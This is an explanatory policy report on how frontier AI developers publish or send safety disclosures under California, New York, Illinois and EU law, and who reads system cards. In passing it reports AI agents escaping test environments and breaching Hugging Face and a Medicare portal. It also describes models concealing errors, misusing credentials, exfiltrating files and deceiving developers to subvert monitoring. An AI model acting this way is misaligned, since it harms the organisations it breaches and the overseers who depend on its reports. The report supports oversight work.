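# Publishing versus notifying: do frontier AI safety disclosures reach the people who need them?

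## What is the difference between publishing a safety disclosure and notifying someone of it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of them releases a model, it usually publishes a system card on its website, which describes the model's capabilities, safety tests, risks and safeguards. The card is open to anyone, but no one is required to read it, and the developer's role ends once it is posted. By contrast, when the same company sends an incident notice to a regulator whose rules require confirmation of receipt, the notice has a named recipient, a date of arrival and an official who must respond to it.

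Posting the system card is passive publication, which means making a document available and leaving readers to find it. Sending the incident notice is proactive notification, which means sending information to a named recipient, by duty or by choice, without waiting for a request. The difference became important in practice in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research centre GovAI, points out that the public learned of these events only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the hacked companies and the AI firms. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports at the time.

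### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a legal requirement for developers to publish a system card when they deploy a model and revise it whenever the model changes substantially. The card would summarise the model's tests, their results and the safeguards that followed. It is most useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, for which tasks, and with what extra precautions. *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of an employer with an AI hiring tool, who may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its job applicants.

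A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. In Anthropic's proposal, the framework has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions, and the company certifies that it is following the framework. Readers can use the framework to judge whether the company's commitments are good enough and compare it with a system card to judge whether the company kept them. Updates need separate attention because they change commitments already in force, and readers can see what changed only by comparing the new text with the old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes version control in AI model documentation as ad hoc or absent. If a company treats its framework the same way, the page will look complete and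 visitors will have no sign that a commitment published last month has been removed.

An incident disclosure is an account of a specific event in which an AI system caused harm, acted without authorisation or escaped a safeguard. OpenAI posted six of them in September 2026, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. They concerned unreleased models that had, among other things, concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online. Readers want to know whether the event affected their own systems, what to shut off or repair, and whether other models could do the same. Delay does more harm here than with the other documents, such as system cards, because a security hole may stay open until someone reads the notice.

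### Posted, sent or demanded

A third route, besides posting and sending, is the compelled request, in which an authority formally demands information. The NTIA used a different division, "push and pull", in which developers push disclosures out to stakeholders and stakeholders pull information by getting access to the systems themselves. That division is useful for arguing about access, but it groups a model card on a website with a letter to a regulator, even though only the letter is addressed to someone.

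The three routes place the work on different people. When a developer posts a disclosure, readers have to find it. *AI Transparency Atlas* lists white papers, code repositories, model cards, system cards and blog posts as places they may have to look. When a developer sends a disclosure, it has to work out who should know, and the recipients have to process whatever they receive. An authority that compels disclosure can obtain what a company left out of its own account, but it must already know enough to ask.

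A developer can share the same information in all three ways. The European Union's Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the developer of a model with systemic risk sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, before putting the model on the market. The developer also publishes a summarised version where necessary and gives the AI Office model documentation on request. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called the Model Reports "basically system cards". The public and the regulator may therefore hold versions of nearly the same document with different amounts of detail, and a reader of the summary cannot tell how much more the AI Office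 saw.

Incident disclosures can follow the same path. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company published a report and notified the AI Office of the incident. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Its information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, according to remarks by the Commission's Henna Virkkunen in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office gained the power to demand such information on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

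A regulator can also know about an incident without having been notified of it. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office was aware of a security incident called RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A formal notice can create duties for the office that receives it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73* of the AI Act, for instance, an authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights when it is notified of certain rights-related incidents, but not when it only reads about them on a company blog.

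### The parts of a duty to notify

A law that only told companies to inform the authorities of accidents would leave almost everything open. A working duty has eight parts.

| Part | What it settles | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or threshold that starts the duty | The developer decides case by case whether there is anything to report |
| Clock | The time allowed, and the moment from which it runs | A notice can come too late to limit the harm and still comply |
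| Addressee | The person or body that must get the notice | The notice lands with an office that has no power over the matter |
| Channel | The means of sending, such as a portal or a staffed phone line | Urgent notices wait among routine mail, or sensitive details leak |
| Content | The facts that the notice must contain | The recipient cannot judge severity and spends the first days asking |
| Acknowledgement | Proof that the addressee has the notice | The sender takes silence for receipt |
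| Follow-up | Later reports, investigation and repairs | The earliest and least informed account remains the only one |
| Penalty | The cost of a late, false or missing notice | Reporting depends on goodwill, and silent companies come off better than candid ones |

Most of the argument is about what should trigger notification. In AI law the trigger is usually a definition of an incident, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that these definitions disagree about near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while the definition of a "critical safety incident" in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer before anyone is hurt. Neither covers near misses in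 general. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that when a country borrows a reporting channel from another field, the channel keeps the trigger it was built for. An AI incident that involves no leak of personal data, service outage or suspicious payment may then not have to be reported, however bad its consequences. Korea's guidance for the financial sector avoids this by treating a concern that an incident may occur as reason enough to report. A wider trigger produces more reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that these burden the senders and the authorities, especially if people must review each one by hand, but also that harms that look trivial singly can add up to something severe. GovAI favours including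 near misses. The case for that is good where near misses are few and grave, as when an agent escapes its test environment, and weaker for everyday malfunctions.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose a developer searching old logs finds a break-in ten weeks after it happened. A fifteen-day deadline counted from the break-in would have passed before anyone knew about it. If the fifteen days start at discovery, a company that rarely reviews its logs is unlikely to report late. The European Commission's template for incident reports has fields for the start date, end date and date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found that it does not formally define these dates.

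California gives safety incident reports a specific recipient and channel. Developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. The statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack hosts, requires a brief report with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. A brief report can be filed quickly, but it is only safe if a fuller account has to follow. The European template follows this approach, with a likely cause in the first report and the root cause in the final one. Even so, GovAI objects that the EU regime requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

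Fines give companies a reason to report, but they can also make a frank report feel like an admission of guilt. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. India's AI guidelines instead keep reports to the national incident database free of any threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. GovAI proposes pilot schemes for safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. These approaches are compatible if the law punishes failure to report and treats the incident itself more leniently, though this would not reassure a company that mainly fears being sued by victims.

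### How far a disclosure gets

Reach is the share of intended recipients who have received, read, understood or acted on a disclosure by a given time. A figure for reach means little unless the reader knows which of these it counts. A disclosure goes through six stages before it produces any result: the developer sends or posts it, it is delivered, someone opens it, someone understands it, that person passes it to someone with authority, and the person with authority acts.

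Each stage can succeed while the next one fails, because each depends on something different. Delivery depends on a correct address and a working channel, and opening depends on whether anyone is watching the inbox. Understanding depends on the reader's training and on how the document is written. Passing it on takes a reader who sees that the matter is beyond their authority and knows whom to call. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that OpenAI's emailed notice of an agent's breach of a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, took nine days to get from a government inbox to the prime minister's office. Action depends on legal powers, money and competing business. The recipient may also properly decide to do nothing, so a lack of visible action does not prove that the notice failed.

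If each of the five steps after sending succeeds in 80 percent of cases, about 33 percent of notices (0.8⁵) end in action. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same improvement helps more at a weaker step. Raising one step from 80 to 100 percent increases the share of notices that end in action by a quarter, while raising a step from 20 to 40 percent doubles it. Real notices can skip steps, since a minister may act on a phone call and never open the document.

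Notifying someone of a safety disclosure means sending it to them, whereas publishing it leaves them to find it, which depends on their already suspecting that there is something to find. Similarly, the existence of a reporting system doesn't show that anyone has used it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes this distinction when it grades incident-reporting arrangements, with separate criteria for an official channel, a legal duty to report, and published official records of the receipt, handling or reporting of specific incidents.

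### Who needs what, and how soon

NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) argues that how a developer should disclose something depends on the audience, which may be affected people and communities, users, experts, developers or regulators. For the question of whether disclosures reach them, these audiences fall into three groups, based on what they can do with the information.

Regulators can compel a company to act, so they need the fullest account, including details too sensitive to publish. The NTIA gives the example of confidential information about large training runs. If an incident is still causing harm, regulators need a first notice within hours or days, even if it is incomplete. A new safety framework is less urgent, but they need it before the developer relies on it to release a model.

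Researchers, including outside evaluators and other developers' safety teams, need the methods behind a claim so that they can check it. A system card that comes out a few weeks late usually does them little harm, but an incident that exposes a flaw shared by other models is urgent for them too. Regulators have different needs, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) illustrates by presenting the same test evidence in two modes. Researchers see the settings and scoring of each test, while regulators and non-technical readers see a plain sentence, for example that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. People the designers interviewed mostly liked the cards, and one said they saved a great deal of time, but these reactions don't show whether the cards led to better decisions.

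The general public mostly needs short, plain disclosures that can be compared across companies. The NTIA suggested a label like the nutrition label on food. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley told the agency that long model cards and system cards, though important, do not serve users or affected communities. People directly affected by an incident need a much shorter message, delivered sooner, that tells them whether it affected them and what to do about it. Posting a disclosure is a particularly poor way to reach them. The NTIA noted that people affected by an AI system may not know that one is in use, and someone who does not know that has no reason to look for a disclosure.

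The agency's remedy was to offer each disclosure at several levels of depth, to suit both lay readers and specialists. This helps people understand a disclosure but does little to get it to them, since they still have to visit the page. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how whoever collects incident reports can summarise the common ones and share the summaries with enforcement agencies, other companies and the public. How soon researchers and the public learn of an incident then depends on how quickly the regulator passes the news on.

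## Which disclosures must frontier AI developers post, and which must they send?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to post their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. The developers must send the state their incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice also send their frameworks and model reports to the regulator. US federal law imposes no general duty to post or send these disclosures. All the notices go to government offices, so researchers and the public depend on what companies post and what officials pass on.

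Most of these duties are new. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Governors then signed state laws in California in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

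### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

Large developers must post a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their use of outside evaluators, the security of their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and their handling of incidents. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must post the new version with a justification within 30 days.

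The justification makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly. However, the act does not define a material change, and it does not require the company to keep the old version online or tell anyone that the page has changed. For up to 30 days, a company may also be working under rules that no outsider has seen.

All frontier developers must post a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national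 security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They do not have to send the report to the state.

Under the act, deploying a model means making it available to third parties for use, which excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A company that keeps a model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it. However, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are the only documents that California requires developers to send routinely.

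All other sending starts with a critical safety incident, which the act defines as any of four events:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it results in death or bodily injury.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

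A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

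These definitions leave out events that many people would expect a developer to report. The theft of a frontier model's weights does not qualify if nobody has yet come to harm. If an agent escapes and wrecks another company's servers without injuring anyone, the incident does not meet the loss-of-control test, and the damage would probably have to exceed $1 billion to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the clause on deception requires no actual harm, but the developer has to judge for itself whether its model's behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. The act's whistleblower chapter does count weight theft that damages property, but that wider definition only helps decide which employees have protection.

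Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The act does not specify which authority, so the developer has to work out whom to call.

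The Office must review the reports that developers send, but it does not have to confirm receipt. Developers may, but need not, file an amended report when they learn more. Employees get firmer guarantees than the state does. Someone who raises a safety concern through a large developer's internal channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. A company that informs staff of their whistleblower rights by annual written notice must make sure that every employee receives and acknowledges the notice.

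The Office and the state's attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Only large frontier developers can be fined under the act, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine if they fail to.

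### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert. The amendment, *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with text modelled closely on California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both use California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word and keep its 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger.

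The Illinois and New York laws differ from California's mainly in requiring developers to report ordinary incidents within 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, they can also start when the developer determines that one has occurred.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 engineers find logs suggesting that a model deceived its monitors in a way that meets the definition, and on 12 March an internal inquiry confirms it. In New York and Illinois the report is due on 4 March if the logs were enough for a reasonable belief. In California the deadline depends on when the company "discovered" the incident, which SB 53 does not define. The report could be due on 16 March, counting from the logs, or on 27 March, counting from the end of the inquiry. New York and Illinois therefore make it harder to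 delay a report by prolonging an investigation.

The shorter deadline has a limited effect because it applies to the same narrow set of events. A theft of weights that has injured nobody doesn't have to be reported under either the 72-hour or the 15-day deadline. Widening the definition of a reportable event would probably give the states more useful information than shortening the deadline again.

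New York's reports go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, the only official who can sue over violations. Sending reports to the attorney general gets them to someone with power to act, but it may also make companies more guarded in what they write. Both states allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for large developers.

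Both laws also require large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement must name the company's main owners and three contacts, at least one of whom must answer official inquiries. New York requires a renewal every two years and Illinois every year, and both require one when the information materially changes. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statements give officials someone to call when a report is unclear or missing, but they contain no safety information.

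New York and Illinois have copied California's rules on posting frameworks, including the 30-day deadline for material changes, though the Illinois framework duty begins only on 1 January 2028. New York's law also authorises its office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks and to supply more information after an incident. Until the office requires developers to send their frameworks, its staff will have to check company websites for them.

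Illinois has added an annual independent third-party audit of large developers, also from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency duties and can see unredacted versions of what the company posted. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so a researcher could collect and compare them automatically but would still have to know where to find them.

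### The European Union

The EU AI Act's main reporting duty for frontier developers is in Article 55. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

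The duty to keep track of incidents addresses a weakness of deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident. By then, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, information about the lead-up is scattered and easily lost. The Commission therefore considers it essential for developers to record relevant information continuously, before anything has gone wrong. The American laws address this less directly, by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, and to follow those frameworks.

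The EU definition of a serious incident covers more kinds of harm than the American one. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, even if no weights were stolen and the model was not out of control, and property damage well below $1 billion can count.

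The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The definition also fits awkwardly with Article 55, because it refers to an "AI system" while the article regulates models, which can cause problems in a laboratory before they are part of any product. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

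"Without undue delay" gives no number of days, but the Code of Practice does. For developers that sign its safety and security chapter, the time for a first report depends on the kind of harm and runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out.
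- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. In California, follow-up reports are optional. The category for cybersecurity breaches also covers some events that the American laws do not, such as a theft of model weights that injures no one.

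artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. A developer that has not signed the Code has only the undefined standard in Article 55 to follow.

Signatories also send the AI Office documents that American developers only have to post. They must give it their full safety framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. The Office could have a changed framework about three weeks before a Californian reader does. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office agrees, signatories may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as they provide an interim one. As in California, this duty applies only to released models, so a model that stays inside the company does not require a Model Report.

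There is little official guidance on Article 55. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for those models in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template as a means of demonstrating compliance. The AI Office later covered incident reporting in an FAQ. None of these documents is binding, so a developer and the Office can reasonably disagree about whether an event was reportable.

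Besides demanding documents, the Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to access models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than a $1 million penalty in California.

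Until August 2026 the Office relied mostly on technical dialogues with developers. Its published answers from that period called these dialogues its primary tool and formal powers a fallback, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reports. Dialogue can bring information in early, but outsiders cannot tell when the Office learned something or how complete the account was. In August the Office began to use its formal powers as well. According to Mätzler, in its first requests for information it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, and it also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Through these channels, the Office can hear about a problem from someone other than the company responsible.

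Article 73 will matter less to frontier developers, because it applies to them only if they themselves provide a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for hiring or for running critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities within 15 days. The limit drops to ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

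The duty was due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The United States federal government

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Under older laws, public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and all 50 states require notice to individuals when certain personal data leaks. A company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data has leaked, no customer has been injured and investors are unaffected.

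In September 2026 members of Congress were considering remedies. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The behaviour itself would trigger a report, so the bill would cover many near misses that the state laws leave out. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions, which is closer to compelled disclosure on request than to notification.

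The three states have already planned for a federal reporting system. Each lets a developer meet state reporting duties by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least equivalent. In California, incident reports could then go to the federal government and not to the state. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy at the same time. Illinois will recognise a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits.

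### What developers do not have to send

In the United States, no law makes a developer tell anyone that it has posted a new system card or changed its safety framework. The EU's AI Office receives the equivalent documents, but only from developers that have signed the Code. Others must hand over documents when the Office demands them.

None of these AI laws requires a developer to send anything to independent researchers, to other developers whose models may share a flaw, or to an organisation that a runaway agent has broken into. Illinois's auditors are the closest to outside recipients, but the developer hires them and may restrict what they copy or take away. The American public will learn about reported incidents mainly from the states' annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will combine and anonymise the incidents, so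 readers may not be able to tell whether a product they use was involved.

California's legislature justified keeping incident reports secret by saying that their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep some details private, but it doesn't apply to a framework or system card that is already online. A company could email those documents to a state office with almost no effort.

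In the table, "the states" means California, New York and Illinois. The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

| Document | Route | Trigger | Clock | Addressee | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed safety framework, the states (Illinois from 2028) | Posted | Material change | 30 days | None | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
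| Transparency report or system card, the states | Posted | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By deployment | None | As above |
| Summary of internal-use risk, the states | Sent in confidence | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency | As above |
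| Incident report, California | Sent | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| Incident report, New York | Sent | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident report, Illinois | Sent | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
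| Emergency notice, the states | Sent | Discovery of an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority | As for incident reports |
| Audit report, Illinois (from 2028) | Posted and sent | Receipt of the annual audit | 30 days | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety framework, EU Code | Sent | Confirmation of the framework or an update | Five business days | AI Office | None in the Code; AI Act fines for breaching the Act |
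| Model Report, EU Code | Sent, with a summary posted where necessary | Putting the model on the market | By market release, with limited extensions | AI Office | None in the Code; AI Act fines for breaching the Act |
| Incident report, EU Article 55 | Sent | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
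| Incident report, EU Article 73 (from December 2027) | Sent | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states within the Act's limits |
| Dangerous model behaviour, US federal law | No general duty | None | None | None | None |

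## Who reads system cards and updates to safety frameworks?

The known readers of system cards and framework updates are a small group of safety researchers, campaigners, technology reporters and people who compile company rankings. Some read very closely and find problems within days. No developer appears to publish a count of readers, so it is unknown how many regulators, business customers or ordinary users read these documents.

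### Readership figures

A web search found no readership, subscriber or download figures for any developer's safety documents, and a search of research preprints found no surveys asking officials, researchers or users whether they read such documents. These two searches could easily have missed something. The companies may also have unpublished figures, since websites routinely log how often visitors open a file, but a download count would measure only how many people opened a card.

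The closest thing to a reader survey is a set of interviews conducted for *Evaluation Cards* between February and April 2026. In them, 12 technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff at nine organisations described what they need from published test results. All 12 work in or around AI evaluation, so their answers don't show how many other people look at system cards.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system against a longer report, and collected 235 responses: 65 from AI developers, 65 from compliance experts and 105 from members of the public. Of the factors examined, the choice between card and report had the most significant effect on how well people did their tasks. Participants found the card quicker to take in, though some thought it too simple for a complicated decision. However, the researchers gave participants the documents,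 so the experiment can't show whether members of the public would look for one on their own.

### Traces that readers leave

Without counts of readers, the best evidence is what readers write. A published review shows that at least one person read a card and understood it well enough to criticise it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, is one of the more thorough reviews of 2026. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

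The reviewers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these relied on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. They also noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions during training. A reader without the older cards would have been unlikely to notice that omission.

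Page references are more precise evidence of what people read. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites pages 88 to 103 of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in its evidence on biological and chemical weapons tests, so someone evidently read that far into the card.

Specialists also read cards for their own work. In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card with test details for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Until then, platforms had relied on a few such classifiers whose makers disclosed very little. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that for the first time they had the information needed to use a child safety system as effectively as possible. Specialists had been calling for this kind of evidence, so posting the card was enough to reach them.

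Press coverage shows that a point in a system card has reached a wider audience, usually with outside help. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said that under OpenAI's own framework this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points to page 29 of the card, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

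Fortune covered the dispute the week after the release. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The case shows that the contents of page 29 reached the readers of a business magazine, but it is unclear whether they prompted the attorney general, the only official who could seek a fine, to act.

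Evidence that legislators use system cards and framework updates is thinner and mostly indirect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking that began in 2023, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers drew on the first edition for the EU AI Act's transparency rules and for a bill in the US Congress. This is the organisers' own account, and it concerns use of the ranking more than use of the company documents behind it.

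The evidence on buyers shows only that cards are available to them. Ask Sage is a platform that offers AI models on government-approved infrastructure. Its *Canonical Provider Documentation* (2026) links to each model's card and puts a badge on models that have none. An official choosing a model there can open its card in one click, but no public evidence shows how many do.

### What the rankings add

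Rankings matter because few people read these documents, and grades let many more people compare the companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using model cards, research papers, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers. On information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and the other six companies received grades between D+ and D-.

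Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in 2025 and found that the average had fallen to about 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. The drop is partly due to changes in the test, as the organisers had changed many of the questions and added companies, but most companies scored in both years also got lower scores. For six companies, the team had to gather the public information itself, using AI agents to help with the search and checking every item by hand.

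A single ranking can mislead readers. In December 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* placed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, among the best documented companies, with a score of about 80 percent. In the same month, Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tied for last place. The first project used language models to check public documents for 23 kinds of information and weighted safety topics heavily. The second also covered training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. Both scores may be fair measures of what each project assessed, but someone who sees only the number can't tell what it covers.

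### Why a card can be read and still not inform

Length is the most obvious obstacle. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or a little over two hours of reading each. In one week around the start of September 2026, four companies released new models.

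Even readers who take the time struggle to compare companies, because developers choose different tests or run the same test under different conditions. Developers also use different headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* counted 947 different section names across five frontier models and 100 cards on Hugging Face, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

Readers can also find the right document but miss the evidence behind its claims. According to Google's short model card, Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the company's critical capability levels. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) points out that this means little without a separate report that defines the levels and describes the tests. Samadi makes a similar point about OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o, which rated the model's overall risk "medium". People may remember the rating but not how OpenAI arrived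 at it.

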